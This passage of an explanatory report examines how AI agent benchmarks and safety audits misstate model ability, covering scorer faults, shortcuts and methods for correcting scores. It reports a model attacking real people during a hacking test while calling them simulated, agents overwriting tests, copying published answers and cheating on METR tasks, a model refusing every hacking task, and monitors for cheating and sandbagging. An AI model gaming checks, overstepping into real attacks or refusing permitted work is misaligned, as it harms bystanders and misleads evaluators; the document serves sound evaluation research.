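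If a behaviour were missing from such lists, that would be weak evidence that it is an artefact of the test. For example, few deployed agents have had the chance to edit the file that shuts them down, so there are unlikely to be many reports of this yet.

### Whether the tests overstate the risk

Much of the evidence that audits exaggerate misbehaviour comes from the testers themselves. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work with Gram, a similar tool for Google's Gemini agents, in which measured sabotage fell close to zero when the environments were more realistic and the agents got fewer nudges to misbehave. Treating an audit score as the probability of misbehaviour in use is therefore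 a mistake, and probably a large one.

Testers reply that an audit is meant to find out what a model might do, so its scenarios can be somewhat implausible. This is reasonable as long as they report the result as a possibility, but not when the implausible detail caused the behaviour, as with GPT-5.5's emails.

Järviniemi and colleagues have a stronger reply to the objection that the model knew it was only in a simulation. Models sometimes believe this when it is false, so a model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation will sometimes misbehave in real situations. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, describing them in its reasoning as simulated. Models also sometimes believe they are in a simulation during ordinary work; OpenAI has reported a rate of 0.76% in its internal traffic.

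The researchers also tested whether the mistaken belief explained the attack. They recreated the incident in a simulator and edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a task, adding as many as 16 statements that the person was real or the internet was live. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. After about four had been added, it usually acknowledged, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Only an explicit instruction not to attack made much difference, and even then the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

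This makes it unlikely that a sincere belief in the simulation was the main cause, but does not rule it out, because the replay was itself simulated and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake. That seems right for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but to estimate how often it will misbehave, a tester still needs to know how it acts when it believes the consequences are real.

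## How far benchmark scores are wrong, in both directions

Errors in capability benchmarks are easier to measure than errors in safety audits, because most tasks have a right answer. An auditor can repair a faulty task, rescore the same agent and compare the results. Audits have found errors ranging from about one to one hundred percentage points, some in the agent's favour and some against it. But many of the largest figures measure how much undeserved credit an agent could get, rather than how much any agent got.

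### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled a checklist from their own experience, 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. The checklist is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the scorer awards a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Faults in the environment mostly break task validity, and faults in the scorer break outcome validity.

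The task checks include whether outside services stay available, whether data from earlier runs remain in the sandbox, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether a reference program can solve the task. The outcome checks depend on the type of scorer. If the scorer searches the agent's reply for the right answer, the auditor checks whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. If it compares databases, the auditor checks whether an agent could reach the expected state by doing nothing. A third part covers reporting, such as whether the developers publish a trivial agent's score.

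Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They estimated the size of the error for five of them:

| Benchmark | Fault | Where | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks | Scorer | 38 points too high |
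| SWE-Lancer (programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Environment | Up to 100 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement in memory | Scorer | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scorer ignores surplus text and accepts some empty answers | Scorer | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | Both | 28 points too low |

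The τ-Bench fault comes from tasks that ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an empty reply also leaves it unchanged and passes. An agent that always returned nothing would score 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, the tests are in a password-protected ZIP archive, but anyone can list and overwrite its contents without the password, so an agent could replace every test with one that always passes.

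These errors are of different kinds. The KernelBench figure comes from checking code that an AI system wrote, while the figures for τ-Bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent with no relevant ability could score. On τ-Bench, a competent agent that reads the ticket rules and refuses deserves its point, so the GPT-4o agent's score may be off by much less than 38 points.

The 28% figure for OSWorld is probably a maximum too. Zhu and colleagues report it as the amount by which broken tasks lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS. But 28% is also the share of Chrome tasks that were broken (13 of 46), so the score could have dropped that much only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 had they worked.

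Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, passed every task and outcome check. Agents have to find a secret string, so there is little room for scoring errors.

### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that agents take

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent could exploit from what it did exploit. Its method, HackDetect, uses a language model to examine the record of a run and determine whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the scorer gave credit for the result. The model has to cite a specific event, file or score for each answer.

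They audited all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, and found shortcuts in 24:

| Source of the shortcut | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The scoring procedure, for example reused inputs in a speed test | 11 |
| Hidden information that the agent can read | 8 |
| A published answer | 4 |
| A predictable pattern in the generated data | 1 |

The first two sources account for 19 of the 24 tasks. In one task with readable hidden information, the agent must train the smallest possible neural network to judge positions in a board game, and the correct test answers are in its container. The agent could return those answers and submit a network with no parameters. In one of the speed tests, the agent's program sorts the same 50 million numbers five times, so it could sort them once and store the result.

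The agent in the sorting task wrote a genuine sorting program, and the record of the board-game task does not show that the agent used the answers. In another AutoLab task, an agent did take the shortcut. It was supposed to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons, but it submitted a published solution and received full marks.

In their abstract, Shao and colleagues describe the result as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. This is the share of tasks with a shortcut or another scoring fault, although a reader could easily think it means that agents cheated in two-thirds of them. One of the 24 faults works against the agent, because contradictory configuration settings can force a score of zero whatever it does.

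Agents took the available shortcut much more often in Frontier Science, whose questions come from research papers. Among 494 successful runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, HackDetect flagged 331 (67%) as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. On a hand-labelled sample, HackDetect missed 9 of 38 such cases and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so 67% may be too low.

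Shao and colleagues measure the effect on the score as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. For Frontier Science they give a gap of 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs, which averaged 0.403. If that is how they calculated it, the evidence is weaker than a rerun with the paper blocked would provide, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

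Whether finding the paper counts as an artefactual success also depends on the target environment. Finding it would help a scientist whose question the literature already answers, but a scientist with a new problem would learn little from the score, because no paper would contain the solution.

Shao and colleagues report four other gaps, all between 0.621 and 1.00. They chose these cases because a comparison was available, so the figures show how bad a fault can be but not the size of the usual error.

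### Correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real bug reports in Python projects. An agent sees the report and the code, but not the tests used to score its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that began after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress.

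OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on a detail of the solution that the description did not require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
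- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 problems. If no agent could pass the flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%.

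But some models do pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, involving Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, evidently because the material had been in their training data.

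The same badly written test can therefore cause errors in both directions. It may fail a model that repairs the bug without having seen the original solution, and pass a model that remembers the solution, even though that memory wouldn't help with a new bug.

Other tests are too lenient. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect repairs, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. The computer that runs the tests also affects the results. The research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

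OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken. Experienced engineers who reviewed the same tasks classified 249 as broken.

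By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least ten points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers found to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

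### The same agents before and after a repair

The clearest measurements come from changing one part of a test and scoring again. Zhu and colleagues did this with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications.

One attack in CVE-Bench is time-based SQL injection. The attacker sends the database a query that makes it pause if a guess about its contents is correct, and can tell from the delay whether the guess was right. The scorer checked the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even where the database would never run it. This faulty check raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

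In another attack, the agent has to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agent was on the same network as that server and could contact it directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents passed this part in every trial run. Closing the direct route lowered the success rate by 10 points.

The first fault was in the scorer and the second in the environment. Both made the agents look better at hacking than they were.

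Other comparisons, including two described elsewhere in this section and one from Anthropic that came up earlier, show changes in both directions:

| Test | What changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, SQL injection | Scorer | −32.5 points |
| CVE-Bench, forbidden server | Environment | −10 points |
| KernelBench, existing solutions checked again | Scorer | About −31 points |
| WildClawBench, one chapter summary | Scorer now rejects an empty submission | −100 points |
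| CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scorer, tasks and scaffold | +53 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model's memory between moves | +25 points |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because auditors repair the faults they already suspect and tend to publish the large ones. The WildClawBench figure comes from a single task, in which the agent read the chapter, wrote nothing and received full marks.

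### What a simplified target leaves out of a hacking test

A hacking test can score attempts correctly and still overstate what an agent could do to a real organisation. Cybench passed the checklist's task and outcome checks, but those checks don't cover whether anyone is defending the target.

On a company network, security staff or monitoring software may notice an intruder and cut the connection. An agent that breaks into an undefended copy of the network has shown that it can carry out the technical steps, but its success is an artefact of the test if defenders on the real network would have stopped it.

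Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly lower an agent's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose an agent never fails in the undefended version. If defenders detect and stop each step with an independent probability *d*, the agent's chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For an attack of 30 steps, this is 55% when *d* is 2% and 21% when *d* is 5%.

Real detection is less regular than this. One alarm may lead defenders to watch everything more closely, and an agent that knows about the defenders may act more quietly. A simplified network can also make an attack harder than in reality, because it may lack the forgotten servers and careless employees that help real intruders. Testers can measure the overall effect only by running the same agent on the same network with the defences on and off, and then with and without the missing machines and users.

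### ARC-AGI-3 and what a model may remember

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a benchmark of small games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarise the history when it grows too long (OpenAI calls this summarising "compaction").

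ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% score required the adapter.

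An earlier OpenAI experiment supports the view that the gap is an artefact. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

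ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use both settings. For someone who wants to know how the model performs in those products, many of its failures with the Standard harness are therefore artefacts of the test setup. Like a stateless firmware emulator, the Standard harness discards information that the target environment would keep. The human baseline is another reason to treat these failures as artefacts, because the people who set it could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

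ARC Prize has two arguments for the Standard harness. The Decoder reports that the foundation told OpenAI that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes the comparison between models fair. It also argues that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep. An agent that is bad at deciding what to write down will struggle whenever it has to resume work from a written record, so for that kind of deployment, the lower score reflects a real limit.

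The concern behind the rule is that a harness can supply the intelligence the test is meant to measure. In one experiment described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A more general harness can also raise scores a lot. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official setup. They also reran the model at a higher setting on games where it had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

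The Provider Adapter includes no such strategy. It preserves the model's own earlier thinking, so the extra 30 points probably don't come from human insight into the games. The 100% score is the better estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in OpenAI's products, though 70.3% better reflects how well it can work from its own notes.

Testing models on a common harness doesn't settle which is better, either. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's Standard score as 79%, nearly nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page has them in the opposite order, with Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The page doesn't name the harness, but these are presumably adapter scores.

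Comparisons over time are also misleading if the harness changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% score. The previous model's official score of 7.8% was measured without the adapter. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

### Why faults matter more near the ceiling

A few broken tasks make little difference when an agent fails most of a benchmark, but they account for a growing share of its failures as the agent improves.

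Suppose a share *b* of the tasks reject every solution, and the agent succeeds at a rate *p* on the others. If it would do equally well on the broken tasks once they were repaired, the share of its recorded failures that are artefactual is

*bp* / (1 − (1 − *b*)*p*).

With 5% of tasks broken, this gives:

| Success rate on sound tasks | Recorded score | Artefactual share of failures |
|---|---|---|
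| 30% | 28.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

Broken tasks also hide progress. If a new model halves the failure rate on sound tasks from 2% to 1%, the recorded failure rate falls only from 6.9% to about 6%. On a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

By contrast, scorers that accept wrong answers raise weak agents' scores most. If a scorer passes one wrong answer in ten, an agent that actually succeeds 10% of the time will score 19%, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will score 95.5%. This is why the τ-Bench fault could rank an agent that does nothing above one built on GPT-4o.

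Near the maximum score, however, false successes can matter again, because a model that has solved the sound tasks can gain points only on the broken ones. A score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified leaves about 96 failures, and OpenAI found 82 flawed problems. Models already pass some of these 82, so the flaws cannot explain all the failures. But a model could now raise its score by remembering more of the original solutions, without getting better at repairing software.

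## Finding, removing and correcting for false failures in agent evaluations

Many of the faults described so far came to light because somebody distrusted a score. A tester can look for them more methodically in six steps, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. run a reference solution;
2. run an agent that does nothing;
3. send the tools malformed and unusual requests;
4. read transcripts of failures and successes;
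5. repair the suspected fault and run the agent again;
6. repeat a sample of runs in a more faithful environment.

The first three can run without the agent under test, so a developer can repeat them whenever the benchmark changes. All six together will still miss some faults, so the tester has to estimate how much those faults distort the score.

### Checks before the agent runs

A reference solution is a piece of work, or a series of actions, that the developers know is correct. The tester runs it with the same sandbox, tools and scorer that will be used for the agent. If it fails, something other than the agent is at fault, such as a missing package or a wrong answer key. The check is most useful for tasks that no agent has solved, because the score doesn't show whether such a task is very hard or impossible. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, audited nine environments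 that every agent had failed. The reference solution passed in all nine, so the tasks were at least possible.

This check doesn't show whether a scorer rejects correct solutions that differ from the reference. Reviewers examined 20 of the *ProbeAgent* environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some scorers required an exact spacing or field order that wasn't in the instructions. A reference solution written to match the scorer will have the right spacing, just as the original programmers' code in SWE-bench Verified used the function name that the tests required. A second solution, written by someone who has seen only the instructions, would catch more of these faults. The reference may also take a shorter route than an agent would, so it can stay within a memory or time limit that a sensible agent would exceed.

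Faulty environments don't necessarily cause many false failures. In a separate audit of 940 failures, *ProbeAgent* classed only 3.1% as artefacts of the harness. An ambiguous format causes the agent to fail a task only when the agent picks the wrong interpretation.

The do-nothing agent tests for false passes. It submits an empty answer to every task, and the tester looks into each pass, such as those on τ-Bench's impossible airline requests. This agent cannot reveal false failures, because it does nothing that a fault could spoil. It also misses scorers that reject an empty answer but accept a plausible wrong one. To catch those, the tester can submit deliberately bad work, such as a program that returns a constant or a reply that lists every possible answer.

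The third step is to use the tools as a confused or careless agent might. The tester misspells a field name, asks for a record that doesn't exist, requests something the rules forbid, repeats a request, and reads back every change to check that it happened. These requests would have exposed the silent search faults in Voroshilov's sandbox and the missing writes in MedAgentBench. The contract checker of Bellibatlu and colleagues automates part of this, but it could not grade 96 of its 180 conditions for tau2-bench because its test calls never reached the relevant data. Faults that appear only after a long series of calls are hard to find this way. The results are also of little use unless the tester knows how the real service would respond.

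### Reading the transcripts

Reading transcripts can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how its researchers examined 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words, from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls across the whole set, searched for telling phrases, and had a language model label the messages in a smaller selection.

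The worst problem found through the counts was that one model kept refusing to do the tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted the refusal as an answer, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scorer had recorded these refusals as failures to solve the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve these tasks, because the model had never tried them.

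Whether those failures are artefacts of the test depends on the target environment. An ordinary customer would get the same refusals, but an attacker who knew how to get around them would not.

For choosing which transcripts to read, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend sampling from both passes and failures, then adding runs that look odd:

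- runs with tool errors such as "command not found" or "permission denied";
- runs that ended at or near a limit on time, tokens or steps;
- successes that took suspiciously few steps;
- cases where a model solved hard tasks and failed easier ones.

The tester picked the odd runs because they looked faulty, so they are useful for finding faults but a poor basis for estimating how common faults are. That estimate needs a separate random sample.

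A reviewer also needs a rule for deciding what counts as the environment's fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used this one for τ-Bench's airline tasks:

1. If the scorer marked the run a success, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the airline's written policy, stop.
3. If the agent ignored a central part of the customer's request, stop.
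4. Look for a fault in the task: an answer key that conflicts with the policy or the database, or instructions that allow more than one reasonable reading.
5. Blame the task only if it has such a fault and the fault is the best explanation of the failure.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or scoring errors, including a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Agents were scored by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

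The two averages imply that agents scored only about 2% on the excluded tasks, as one would expect of broken tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so part of the rise comes from how they searched. And because the rule stops at any recorded success, it couldn't find false successes like those of the do-nothing agent on the same benchmark, so the 40.0% is corrected only for false failures.

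Silent tool faults may not appear in a transcript, and some of the agent's own errors don't either. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines AI agents doing scientific research, lists several errors, such as confused units or test data that leaked into training, that a reviewer can detect only by recalculating a result from the agent's code and data. It therefore gives its reviewing model a sandbox for rerunning calculations that need little compute. It also makes the model work through each stage of the run separately, because a model asked only for general criticism tends to focus on the last few thousand tokens of a transcript that may exceed four million characters.

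### How accurate reviewers are

Kirgis and colleagues compared their own verdicts on the 50 airline tasks with those of two language models and of a team at Amazon that had reviewed the same tasks by hand. If their own verdicts are correct, the others did as follows:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged as faulty | Correct flags | Sound tasks flagged | Faulty tasks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
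| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the reviewer found. The models missed very few faulty tasks but flagged too many sound ones. A tester who removed every task that GPT-5 flagged would lose 12 of the 25 sound tasks. The models' recall may be overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues made their own checks after seeing an initial set of automated verdicts. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at telling faulty tasks from sound ones.

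Two careful human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so the reference verdicts aren't beyond dispute either. Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. The human teams agreed on 82% of tasks and would have agreed on 50% by chance, so κ is 0.64. By the same calculation, it is 0.60 between Sonnet 4.5 and the authors, and 0.44 for GPT-5.

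Raw percentage agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of how agents respond to false accusations, two people judged whether new test tasks were fit for release. They agreed 93.2% of the time, yet κ was again 0.64, which implies chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

The accuracy of labels depends heavily on the question. For *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents with injected faults, a small model and two people labelled the same runs. In detecting failures, the model agreed with the two people (κ of 0.78 and 0.72) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.75). Refusals are easier still to label. Dubois and colleagues report that a model labelling refusals reached an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means perfect precision and recall. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What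 the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, found that labels for whether an agent had verified its work had a κ of only 0.29 under human review. Verification is much harder to label than refusal because it can require deciding whether a second calculation was really a check of the first.

Human reviewers also miss errors, especially when a run has already passed. In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), which covers two business analytics agents, a human reviewer changed nine verdicts from pass to fail after an automated check flagged them. Five involved database queries with a wrong filter that happened to return correct results. In the other four, the agent had misread what a calculation meant, and its explanation had been accepted by the reviewer, who didn't know that metric.

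The usual compromise is to have a model read every run and a person check the ones it flags. METR did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor built on GPT-5 searched 385 runs for cheating, meaning successes obtained by exploiting the test. It flagged 27, which METR checked by hand, confirming 14.

This arrangement corrects false alarms but not the cases the monitor misses. The monitor caught 95% of known cheating by earlier models, though cheating that someone has already noticed may be easier to catch than the rest. METR had no reliable labels for checking its monitors, so it built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of manually reviewed transcripts. The GPT-5 monitor caught 79% of the collection's artificial examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). To estimate what a monitor misses in a new evaluation, someone has to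 read a random sample of the runs it did not flag.

### Repairing the fault and running the agent again

A transcript can suggest that a broken tool caused a failure, but the agent might have failed anyway. When Anthropic raised the memory allowance, more than half of the infrastructure errors disappeared, but the success rate did not clearly change. The surest test is to repair the suspected fault, change nothing else and rerun the same agent.

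After a repair, the tester should rerun the successes as well as the failures. A repair can also remove a shortcut, as it did in CVE-Bench, and a tester who reruns only the failures will miss any successes that depended on it. Rerunning only the failures would also raise the score even if the repair did nothing, because some would succeed by luck on the second attempt. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 75% if it got a second try at every failure.

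Random variation also limits what a rerun can detect. A tester needs about 385 independent runs before the repair and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. *AgentCheck* reduces this variation by giving every agent the same stored tool responses. Repeating 36 scenarios gave identical outcomes, so a change after an injected fault is probably due to the fault. However, a repaired tool may lead the agent to make a request that has no stored response.

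This step only tests faults that are already suspected, so a fault that the previous four steps missed will still be there in both sets of runs.

### Repeating a sample in a more faithful environment

In the last step, the tester runs the agent on a random sample of tasks with the real service in a test account, with people instead of simulated users, or with expert reviewers instead of the scorer. This is the closest equivalent of replaying a firmware crash on the device. It can reveal unsuspected false failures and false passes because nobody has to guess the cause first.

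METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for the scorer. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that only ran tests would have recorded these results as successes. Those successes would be artefactual if the aim is code that a project can accept, but not if the aim is a program that runs.

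A sample of this kind is usually small and will miss rare faults. The better environment is still a substitute for the real one. For example, a test account may hold tidier data than a real account. An agent whose results vary between runs can also pass in one environment and fail in the other by chance, so each task needs several runs in both.

### What evaluators do with invalid runs

METR (2024) classes a failure as spurious if it is easy to fix and doesn't reflect a real limit of the model, and as real if it has no obvious fix. In between are "tradeoffs", where the obvious fix might cause problems on other tasks. When a failure is spurious, the evaluator may count the run as a success, patch the problem by hand, or repair the cause and run the task again. METR warned in its accompanying guide that finding and correcting failures this way can take a lot of labour.

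Repairing and rerunning is the best of the three, because the other two rely on someone's judgement. Counting the run as a success assumes the agent would have completed everything after the fault, which becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

METR has also removed whole tasks to see how much they affect its estimate of a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or needed something the agent lacked. Without them, the estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called removing the tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failures.

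It treats cheating the other way round, by marking a confirmed case as a failure. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this lowered the estimate by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same scaffold, the rule determined the result:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
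| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities.

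The UK AI Security Institute's published examples don't follow a single rule for excluding runs. For the model that refused so often, its researchers kept the runs and narrowed the claim. Dubois and colleagues, many of whom work at the institute, filtered out empty and incomplete runs before the analysis in their worked example. They say the decision to exclude such runs should depend on the purpose. Filtering is reasonable for studying refusals but risky for measuring a success rate, since a run may be incomplete because the task was long or the sandbox failed.

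Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each automated label with the evidence for it, any human correction, and a record of whether the question applied to that run and whether a limit or server failure cut the run short. When an outside service fails, Zhu and colleagues would go further and have the software stop the evaluation and alert the user. With either approach, the evaluator should set the rule before seeing the scores and apply it to every agent. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse a favoured model's failures while counting a rival's.

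### Correcting the score

Some faults are too expensive to repair, or appear only after the evaluation is over. A tester who knows roughly how often they change the outcome can still correct the average. Let

- *p* be the true success rate, meaning the rate in the target environment;
- *a* be the chance that the environment spoils a run that would have succeeded;
- *s* be the chance that a run that should fail is scored as a success;
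- *q* be the success rate that the test records.

Recorded successes come from two sources, the deserved successes that survive and the failures that slip through, so

*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *s*) / (1 − *a* − *s*).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. In that setting, 1 − *a* is the test's sensitivity and 1 − *s* is its specificity.

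Suppose a test records 52% success, the environment spoils 15% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the scorer passes 4% of those that should fail. Then *p* = (0.52 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.04) = 0.48 / 0.81, or about 0.59. A tester who looked only at failures would miss *s* and calculate 0.52 / 0.85, or about 0.61. The difference is small here because *s* is small, but ignoring *s* always makes the agent look better.

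A common mistake is to put the wrong percentages into the formula. With these rates, about 593 of 1,000 runs would have succeeded in the target environment, and the test wrongly fails 89 of them, so *a* is 15% (89 of 593). The test records 480 failures altogether, so a reviewer who reads those failures will find that 18.5% are false (89 of 480). Using 18.5% for *a* would give an estimated success rate of 0.62 instead of 0.59.

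Transcript reviews produce shares of recorded outcomes, so a different form is easier to use with them. If *f* is the share of recorded failures that should have been successes and *g* is the share of recorded successes that should have been failures, then

*p* = *q*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *q*)*f*.

In the example, *g* is 3.1% and *f* is 18.5%, which again gives 0.59. The reviewer must judge whether each run would have succeeded without the fault, not only whether something broke. A good way to estimate this is to repair the fault and rerun a sample of the affected runs.

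#### When faults reverse a ranking

A faulty environment can put some agents at a disadvantage even when every agent faces the same faults, because agents use their tools differently. Anthropic's memory limit, for instance, stopped models that installed large packages but not those that wrote the code for the mathematics themselves.

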